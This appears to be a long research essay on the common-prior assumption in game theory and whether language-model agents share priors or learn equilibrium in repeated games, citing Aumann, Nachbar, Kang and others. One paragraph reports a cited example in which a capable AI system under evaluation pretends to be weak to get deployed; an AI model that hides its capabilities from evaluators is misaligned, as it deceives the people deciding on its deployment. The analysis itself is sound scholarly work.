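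The device picks one of the three combinations in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3. A player that sees "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding earns 4 on average and insisting earns 3.5. A player that sees "insist" knows that the other will yield, so insisting earns 7 and yielding earns 6. Each player averages 5 points, compared with about 4.7 in the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium.

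Aumann proved that if players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each chooses the best action given its information, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. They don't need a device to coordinate their actions because their private information takes its place. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

Without a common prior, predictions are much weaker. Two agents might both defect in every round of a repeated dilemma because each is wrongly sure that the other always cooperates. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3 points, although their rationality is common knowledge. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that some outcomes can still be ruled out even without the assumption.

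Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that whether Nash equilibrium requires a common prior depends on the number of players. Even without a common prior, two players' forecasts of each other form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, that both are rational, and each other's forecasts. ("Know" here means assigning probability 1.) For example, if Bob thinks that Ann may cooperate, he also knows that she is rational and what she expects of him, so cooperating must be a best response to what she expects. The same is true of every action that either player considers possible. In a repeated dilemma, the forecasts would have to cover whole strategies. Two agents there can easily miss equilibrium, even with a common prior, because neither knows the other's forecast.

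With three or more players, the forecasts are guaranteed to form a Nash equilibrium only if they are common knowledge and the players share a prior. In an example by Aumann and Brandenburger, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins a point if they match, and Colin wins one if they don't. Matt either takes a safe 2 points or bets on a match, which gives him 3 points or nothing. Matt thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, and they think the same of each other. But Matt puts the probability of a match at 3/4, while Rowena and Colin each put it at 1/2. He therefore values the bet at 2.25 points and takes it. All of this is common knowledge, and everybody is rational. Yet the forecasts are not a Nash equilibrium, because in an equilibrium Rowena and Colin would choose independently, and the bet would be worth only 1.5 points. An agent that expects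 its two partners to act alike because they run the same model may be in Matt's position.

### A bet that both sides accept

When players lack a common prior, there is a bet that both want to make. In the pair whose product is 16, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to their types matching and the partner assigns 0.5, whatever their types are. If the agent pays the partner 0.65 points for a ticket that pays 1 point when the types match, each expects to gain 0.15 points. Every type would accept this trade, so neither player learns anything about the other's type from its acceptance, and neither has a reason to reconsider.

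A common prior makes such a bet impossible. If every type of the agent and every type of the partner expected to gain, both players' average gains under the prior would be positive. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages must add up to zero. The converse also holds when there are finitely many types, so the absence of such bets is then equivalent to a common prior. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) traces this equivalence to a 1994 paper by the economist Stephen Morris.

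The bet is not always a simple wager on one event. Bonanno and Nehring discuss an example by another economist, Faruk Gul, which works as follows with Ann and Bob as the players. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, which Ann considers equally likely in any weather. All of this is common knowledge. The product of the odds is 1.5, so no common prior exists. Ann and Bob nevertheless don't violate the agreement theorem, since there is no uncertain event for which both of their probabilities are common knowledge. They would still trade a contract with these payments:

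| | Bob's probability of rain is 0.4 | Bob's probability of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 0.22 |
| **No rain** | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ann values the contract at 0.11 in either weather, and Bob values it at 0.12 with either probability, so she is willing to sell and he is willing to buy at 0.115.

An incoherent agent can be certain to lose on its own bets, as in the earlier example of an agent whose direct and joint answers were 0.6 and 0.7, whereas players without a common prior are certain to lose only on their combined bets. For example, a middleman could sell the agent the ticket on matching types for 0.75, buy an identical one from its partner for 0.55, and keep 0.20 whatever the types are.

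### The dispute over the assumption

In his 1987 paper, Aumann defends the assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Nobody can be wrong about what they like, but people do criticise each other for wishful thinking, and they ask experts for probabilities. People with different information may reasonably assign different probabilities, but Aumann sees no rational basis for a difference between "people who have always been fed precisely the same information". He adds that a common prior is useful in practice because it lets economists study the effects of information separately from other sources of disagreement.

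In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why economists treat utilities as personal but not probabilities. He also argues against the assumption using the agreement theorem, which implies that people who share a prior cannot publicly disagree about anything, even if they started with different information. Apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory that rules this out will miss important features of the world. One could reply that their opinions are seldom common knowledge in the strict sense, or that they are less rational than they appear, but then the theorem would also have little bearing on actual disagreements.

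In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul questioned whether the common-prior assumption is meaningful under either of two interpretations of the model. In the first, the states only represent the players' current belief hierarchies. There was never an earlier stage at which the players had the same information, so it is unclear what a prior would be. In the second, that stage did exist, but the players would then have assigned probabilities to their own future actions, which Gul regards as foreign to Bayesian decision theory.

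Aumann published a reply to Gul the same year. He had already answered the worry about players' own actions in his 1987 paper. The model there describes the game as an outside observer sees it. The observer doesn't know what the players will choose, so including their choices in the states does not restrict their freedom. Bonanno and Nehring answer the objection about the missing earlier stage. They show that a form of the assumption can be stated entirely in terms of present beliefs, as the absence of any commonly known disagreement, including one about the value of a contract like Ann's and Bob's. This makes the assumption's meaning clear but gives no reason to think it is true. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, is unconvinced by Aumann's defence, which he calls purely formal. He suggests interpreting a common prior as symmetric reasoning between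 the players instead.

### Why language models may not share a prior

Aumann's argument is about agents with the same information, but models from different developers have had different training. Treating that training as information, received after a stage when the models shared a prior, doesn't solve the problem. An untrained network has no beliefs about partners in a dilemma, so the earlier stage would be as fictitious as the one Gul rejects. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay about a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses a stricter standard, under which an agent should treat the details of its own creation like evidence on which it has updated. A model that met this standard would assess how much of its trust in partners was an accident of its training. Training isn't guaranteed to produce such models, and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet expected different depths of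 reasoning from the same described opponent, which shows that models can start with very different beliefs.

Agents with different prompts can still have a common prior if they know how the prompts were generated. Suppose each prompt gives the agent's own type and explains that a program drew both agents' types together, with probability 0.4 for each matching pair and 0.1 for each mismatched pair. The agents then have different information but the same prior, provided they believe the explanation. If the prompts omit it, each agent has to guess what its partner's prompt might contain, and two models may guess differently.

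Agents may also disagree about who is playing. One agent may suspect that its partner is a short program in an experiment, while the partner thinks the agent is a person with something at stake. They may also disagree about the game itself. For example, the partner may think another round is less likely than the agent does, and so need to trust the agent more for cooperation to be worthwhile. An agent unaware of this difference will expect too much cooperation. If both are aware of it and neither changes its estimate, they lack a common prior, and both would accept a bet on whether the next round takes place.

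### Copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same weights, so the same text gives them the same probabilities. This makes them the most plausible candidates for a common prior and comes close to what Hédoin means by symmetric reasoning. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested whether copies can coordinate without communicating. They told 13 models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters) that the other player was running the same model, then had them play single-round games with two to ten actions. Each copy stated a probability for every action.

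A score of 0 means two copies of a model earned as much as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 means they earned the highest possible joint payoff, and −1 means they earned the lowest. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 or more in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two others. Most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Several open-weight models did badly in games that reward the copies for choosing differently, and three Gemma models scored below −0.5 because their copies tended to choose the same action.

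Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can make some use of knowing that they face a copy, mainly in games that reward choosing the same action. But two copies that favour the same action will match even if neither thinks about the other. Every model was told that it faced a copy, so we can't tell from the scores how much this information mattered. A comparison group that expected a different model would help measure its effect.

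A common prior and ordinary rationality cannot explain high scores in the prisoner's dilemma, since by Aumann's theorem they lead to mutual defection. The copies may have cared about more than their own points, or failed to see that defecting scores higher. Each may also have reasoned that its copy would make the same choice. This reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, conflicts with a premise Hédoin finds implicit in the theorem, that players' choices and beliefs are causally independent.

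Low scores in games that reward players for choosing differently aren't evidence against a common prior, because two copies of a model with the same prior and the same prompt have no way to decide which of them should do what. GPT-5.6 Luna scored well in these games, which suggests that its copies found some difference to use. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a player label to break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If those labels appeared in the prompts, a capable model could have used them.

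Coordination was much less reliable when two teams of two or three agents played. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open-weight models in these games. Nearly all of these models scored below equilibrium in nearly every kind of game with three actions.

The study measured the copies' choices and payoffs but did not ask what they expected of each other, so it doesn't show whether they share a prior. The odds test can't settle this with only two types. If both players turn types into beliefs by the same rule, the agent's odds of a match equal the partner's, and the product is always 1. With three types, even copies can lack a common prior. Suppose each agent's prompt assigns it the colour red, green or blue. A red agent thinks its partner is green with probability 0.6, and red or blue with probability 0.2 each. Likewise, a green agent assigns 0.6 to blue and a blue agent assigns 0.6 to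 red, with 0.2 for each of the other colours. Both copies would then accept a bet in which a player wins a point from its partner if the partner's colour follows its own in the cycle red, green, blue, red, because each expects to gain 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points.

### What people expect of language models

When a person plays a language model, the two have little reason to start from the same prior. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied people's expectations of the models in a laboratory experiment in April 2024. Seventy-two students played a beauty contest in groups of three, once against other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude v2. The number closest to two thirds of the average won £3. The students' average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004). Half of the students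 chose a lower number against the models than against people, and more of them chose the equilibrium number, 0. Students with strong strategic reasoning accounted for most of this shift. Those who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, less expectedly, the models' willingness to cooperate.

Both models chose 50. The students who expected sophisticated play were badly wrong about these two models, which are now very old, but their mistake didn't stop them from winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Even a student who chose 0 would win, since the target would be 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students therefore couldn't tell from winning that they had misjudged their opponents.

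Wrong expectations don't prove that there was no common prior, because even a well-founded forecast can fail in a particular case. Barak and Costa-Gomes did not ask the models what they expected of the students, so the two sets of expectations can't be compared. They also observe that people have no established prior about how a language model will play. Two students with the same information could therefore disagree about the models' play, both with each other and with the models.

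### Two theories without the assumption

In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) allow each player to have its own view of the game. Their model contains a set of influence diagrams, which are graphs that show a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs and how these depend on one another. Each diagram comes with every player's probabilities over the whole set, so a player can be wrong about the game and about what others think the game is. The players must be certain of their own beliefs, but they need not share a prior.

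In their example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1. The human can see the system's true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if it reports them honestly. The system wants to be deployed, but thinks that the human can see only its report and is trying to screen out dangerous capabilities. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the human rejects it for lying. Each player acts sensibly given its own view, but their combined behaviour is not an equilibrium of either player's version of the game.

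Nash equilibria still exist in this framework, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider them unrealistic because they can require a player to act as if it knew about choices that make no sense from its point of view. They propose cutting the hierarchy off at a finite depth, finding a best response at the deepest level, then a best response to that one level up, and so on until every player in the real game has a policy. This method gives up the infinite hierarchy and the mutual consistency of an equilibrium. As in level-k reasoning, the prediction can depend on where the hierarchy stops. A researcher applying the method to language-model agents would first have to find out what game each agent thinks it is playing.

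Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication two agents need to reach agreement without a common prior. They exchange messages, such as their current estimates of how good an outcome will be, until their estimates differ by at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a common prior, the number of messages needed is at most of order 1/(δε²), however many states the task has. Without one, Nayebi proves an upper bound of order

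D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. The bound does not depend on how far apart the priors start, because the agents can construct a common prior through their messages. But D can be enormous. A task described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 30 has more than a billion.

This analysis replaces exact agreement with approximate agreement but retains some strong assumptions. Nayebi assumes that the agents know at the outset what information each could have received in every state, which for language models would mean knowing every prompt the other might have seen. The bound also requires unlimited computing power and noiseless messages. With limited computation and noisy messages, the resources needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially. In a dilemma, an agent may also gain by misreporting its estimates, whereas Nayebi's agents are trying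 to agree.

### Running the odds test on elicited beliefs

One possible experiment, proposed here, applies the odds test to two different models. The tester gives both models the rules of a repeated dilemma and tells them that each player has received one of two private notes. One note recommends protecting one's own score, and the other recommends building trust. The prompt quotes both notes but does not explain how they were assigned. For each model, one copy sees the first note and another sees the second. Each copy states the probability that its partner received the same note. The tester then multiplies the odds from the first model's two copies and divides the result by the product of the odds from the second model's two copies.

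The result is sensitive to noise. If one copy answers 0.85 instead of 0.8, its odds rise from 4 to 5.7 and the product rises by 42 per cent. The tester should therefore ask many copies and average the logarithms of their odds. Exaggeration of the odds of a match cancels only if both models exaggerate by the same factor. Suppose both models believe 0.8, but the first reports odds of 8 instead of 4. The product is then 4, which looks like a missing common prior but is only a difference in how the models report their beliefs. Checking framing stability first would help to detect this. As a control, the tester could repeat the experiment with prompts that state the probabilities a program used to assign the notes. If the product still differs from 1, the models have misunderstood or disbelieved the prompt, or misreported their beliefs.

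A product far from 1 does not prove that the agents lack a common prior. For any finite model of players whose priors give positive probability to the same states, and for any finite order of belief, there is another finite model with a common prior and the same beliefs up to that order. The four answers rule out a common prior only if the notes are the agents' only private information and the answers are common knowledge. The tester can come closer to meeting these conditions by showing all four answers to new copies of both models, telling them that everyone has seen the same list, and asking again. If the product then moves to 1, the models may have updated on each other's answers. If it stays at 16, the tester can offer the bet on matching notes at a price of 0.65. If the answers reflect the copies' beliefs, one model's copies should buy the bet and the other's should sell it, whichever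 note they received.

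## Whether repeated play can replace a common prior

Two agents with different priors may still predict each other well after a hundred rounds. Both see the same moves, and their priors may matter less as they see more of them. Repeated play might then align their expectations, as a common prior does in theory.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. It has four premises:

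- The game has no last round, and every player sees all the moves.
- Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a belief about the others' strategies for the whole game.
- Each player updates this belief by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it.
- Each player's belief contains a "grain of truth". In the simple form of this condition, the belief gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use.

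The players need not share a prior or know each other's payoffs. If the premises hold, their forecasts of future play become accurate in the long run, and their play comes to resemble Nash equilibrium play.

A short calculation shows why a small grain of truth is enough. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.01 to its partner's actual strategy, which is deterministic. The product of the probabilities the agent forecast for the partner's actual moves can never fall below 0.01, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. The partner can therefore make at most six moves to which the agent gave a probability of 0.5 or less, however long the game lasts.

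The theorem covers only forecasts about the path of play, meaning the moves that the players' actual strategies produce. Beliefs about what would follow a deviation can stay wrong forever, because the players never see evidence that would correct them. Play can still resemble an equilibrium, since some other pair of strategies would produce the same moves, along with the responses to deviations that the players expect.

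### Agreement about moves, disagreement about deviations

Suppose Ann and Bob play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in which each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Each has a fixed belief about how common three strategies are among players in general, and applies it to the other. Ann plays grim trigger and Bob plays tit-for-tat. Each gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, so each belief contains a grain of truth.

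| Strategy | Ann, before play | Bob, before play | Ann, after mutual cooperation | Bob, after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| Grim trigger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

Ann's first forecast of cooperation is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8. Both do best to cooperate in round one. Ann expects a total of 19.5 points if she cooperates then and at most 13.5 if she defects, while Bob expects 25.8 if he cooperates and at most 23.9 if he defects. After one round of mutual cooperation, each is certain that the other will cooperate again, and both are right in every later round.

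The last two columns never change, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves as long as both players cooperate. Ann thinks that a defection against a cooperating player would probably end cooperation for good, while Bob thinks that it would probably interrupt it for one round. If a program fault turns one of Bob's moves into a defection, he expects one punishment and then, with probability 0.875, a return to cooperation. Ann instead defects for the rest of the game, and Bob would have had no warning of this even after fifty correct forecasts in a row.

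Wrong beliefs about how a partner would respond to a deviation can also keep players in a bad outcome. Suppose two agents both open with defection and then copy the partner's last move. Each believes that its partner uses this same strategy with probability 0.05 and always defects with probability 0.95. Trying cooperation once would lose 1 point against a permanent defector and gain 17 against a copier, an average change of 0.05 × 17 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.1 points, so neither tries it. Both correctly predict defection in every round, and each scores 10 points in total instead of the 30 it would get if both always cooperated.

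### Nachbar's objection

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to justify. A player that doesn't know its partner's strategy could try to satisfy the condition by giving weight to a wide range of strategies. But *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that, in many games, if both players best respond to beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

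The working-paper version, Nachbar (1996), illustrates the problem with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every round. The best response is to watch the other's first move and then stick to whatever beats it, which is not one of the three strategies. Say Ann wants a match, Bob wants a mismatch, and both open with heads. After that, Ann always shows heads and Bob always shows tails. Once Ann has seen both heads and tails from Bob, she concludes that he is tossing a coin. From then on she forecasts tails with probability 0.5, although he always shows tails, and she loses every round. Given her belief, showing heads is not a mistake, because no move does better against a fair coin.

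Adding more strategies to a player's beliefs does not help, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. A player also cannot prepare for every possible strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent that cooperates whenever the rule gives cooperation a probability of 0.5 or less and defects otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round.

Nachbar's theorem covers hide-and-seek, which is the same game as matching pennies, but not the standard prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single round. A similar conflict can still arise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to its partner always cooperating and 0.1 to its partner playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs and discounting of Ann and Bob's game, the agent's best plan is to defect in the first two rounds. It then keeps defecting if the partner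 cooperated in round two, and otherwise cooperates from then on. A partner that expects one of the four simple strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger) assigns this plan zero probability. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent defects twice and then cooperates, which contradicts all four strategies.

### Replies to the objection

Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to predict only the play that best responses would produce. Nachbar's proof relies on an opposing strategy, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin", that makes the player's own strategy do badly. In many coordination games, using the evil twin also harms the opponent, so an optimising opponent would never use it and the player can safely rule it out. In matching pennies, each player gains only when the other loses, so Nachbar's result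 can still apply.

Another reply relaxes the requirement that players best respond. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and plays nearly a best response to it. The player often tests the hypothesis against recent moves and adopts a new one when it fails. Nachbar warns that a player's strategy has to be nearly optimal after every history the player considers possible, because a strategy that is nearly optimal only at the start of the game can still do badly after a history the player had thought unlikely.

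A third approach enlarges the set of strategies until it contains suitable responses to beliefs about that set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) does this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Kalai and Lehrer's result then applies, but only if all players have the same oracle.

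The players in that construction therefore still share something from the start. Norman describes the grain of truth as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires. Repeated play can make a common prior unnecessary, but only if the players' beliefs already allow for each other's behaviour.

### A theorem about language-model agents

Enoch Hyunwook Kang's March 2026 paper, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this theory to language models. Kang argues that these models don't reliably choose best responses, because they sample their answers at random. Kang therefore studies agents that draw one hypothesis about the partner's strategy from their current beliefs and best respond to it.

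With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Kang proves that such an agent loses at most

D = 1 − Σ p(s)²

compared with a best response to its whole belief, where p(s) is its probability for strategy s. D is the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.42 for an agent that gives two strategies 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.02 once the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. An agent that becomes sure of its partner's strategy therefore ends up close to a best response.

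The main theorem assumes a grain of truth and agents that eventually come close to best responses along the realised path. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. Under these conditions, with probability 1, play gets arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays that close. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the result concerns the path of play, and the equilibrium may be mutual defection.

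To show that sampling agents meet these conditions, Kang assumes that each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes its partner's true one. Kang also assumes that every strategy on the list gives every move at least some minimum probability, and that the wrong strategies keep making predictions detectably different from the true one's. Ann and Bob's beliefs don't satisfy the last assumption, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger predict the same moves forever. Occasional random defections would make their predictions differ.

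But the minimum probability is hard to combine with best response. An agent that best responds never plays an inferior move, so its strategy can't be on its partner's list unless the agent is indifferent between its moves. Small random errors would remove this contradiction, but the agents would then be only nearly optimal, and the guarantee should hold only to within a margin that depends on the error rate.

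### What the experiments tested

Kang's experiments paired two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, a pricing game with promotions, a game about helping someone who may shirk, and a market where the seller chooses the quality. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the scores are averages over rounds 161 to 180 of 20 matches. The model chose a move directly, predicted its partner's next move first, or used the sampling method. The table gives the percentage of scored rounds in the prisoner's dilemma that matched an equilibrium.

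| Condition | Direct choice | Predict, then choose | Sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 60.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Cooperation by grim trigger, payoffs known | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy results | 60.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Cooperation by grim trigger, payoffs learned from noisy results | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 |

In the other four games with known payoffs, the sampling method followed a specified cooperative equilibrium in 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of rounds, and the other two methods never did.

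The "any equilibrium" measure is lenient in the prisoner's dilemma. It counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so two players tossing coins would score 50 per cent. The grim-trigger conditions are stricter, but in them the experimenter prompted both copies to strongly expect grim trigger, and so supplied the matching expectations that the theory is supposed to explain. No condition paired different models or gave the players conflicting priors.

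The sampling method also uses Qwen only to name a strategy for its partner from a list. A program then simulates each of the agent's possible strategies against the named one over the next 20 rounds, and plays the next move of the strategy that scores best. High scores therefore reflect the model and the planning program together, and don't show that the model itself best responds to its beliefs.

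It's also unclear whether these agents meet the theorem's assumptions. Each can switch strategies every round as its inference changes, so its actual strategy is the whole procedure of inferring and planning, which is not on its partner's list. This is Nachbar's problem again, and although it may do little harm once both agents have settled on cooperation, the proof doesn't cover it.

### Short memories, short games and changing partners

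The theorems assume that agents learn from the entire history. Suppose a partner cooperates at a rate of 0.8, and the agent is unsure whether the rate is 0.8 or 0.7. Ten rounds typically multiply the odds on the true rate by only about 1.3, while 200 rounds multiply them by about 170. An agent that sees only the last ten rounds has only ten rounds of evidence, however long the game lasts. Kang allows strategies with limited memory and proves that a best response to a partner that remembers ten rounds needs to consider only those ten. But an agent has to know the partner's strategy to compute that response, and learning the strategy can take much longer than ten rounds. Even a full history may not be enough, because the models Sobotka and colleagues tested followed Bayes' rule less closely in later rounds.

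Short games are a problem because neither theorem gives a round by which forecasts must be accurate. An agent that gives its partner's true strategy a probability of 0.01 may be badly surprised six times. A game with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one lasts four rounds on average, so it will often end before the agents have finished learning. Agents that meet the same partner in many games could treat those games as one long game if their prompts include records of the earlier ones.

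The assumptions still hold when a partner learns, because its way of learning is part of one fixed strategy. They fail if a developer replaces the partner's model halfway through, unless the agent gave some probability to that change. In the earlier example, reliable partners cooperate with probability 0.8 and unreliable ones with probability 0.3, so ten cooperative moves multiply the odds that the partner is reliable by about 18,000. If an unreliable partner then takes over and the agent doesn't allow for replacement, it needs about 17 more rounds on average to return to its original odds. With a new partner every ten rounds, its forecasts might never settle.

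An agent that expects changes adapts faster but never becomes certain. Kang encourages such adaptation by prompting the model to prioritise recent behaviour if it detects a shift. This is sensible when dealing with real partners, but the proof assumes fixed strategies.

### Why later agreement is not evidence of a common prior

From round two on, Ann and Bob make identical forecasts of cooperation. Two players who both started with Ann's opinions, or both with Bob's, would have made the same forecasts, so a tester who saw only these forecasts could not tell whether the players started with a common prior. In the agreement theorem, a shared prior is a premise and equal probabilities are the conclusion. The reverse inference fails because learning can also produce equal probabilities.

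Ann and Bob would also still bet against each other. Suppose a ticket pays 1 point if another player from the same population, who has cooperated so far, would forgive a single defection. Ann values the ticket at 0.2 and Bob values it at 0.875, so Ann would sell it to Bob at 0.5. But neither would find anyone to take a bet on the other's next move in their own game.

A tester looking for differences in priors therefore has to ask before play begins or about histories that play has not reached. In a proposed experiment, copies of two different models would forecast one player's moves in a game between two other players. Some copies of each model would see only the rules, others would see 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, and the rest would see those 50 rounds followed by the other player's defection and the punishment for it. Both models would see the same records, so differences between their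 forecasts could not come from seeing different moves. If the models learn as the theory describes, their forecasts should be close after the 50 cooperative rounds but could differ widely on whether cooperation will resume after the punishment.
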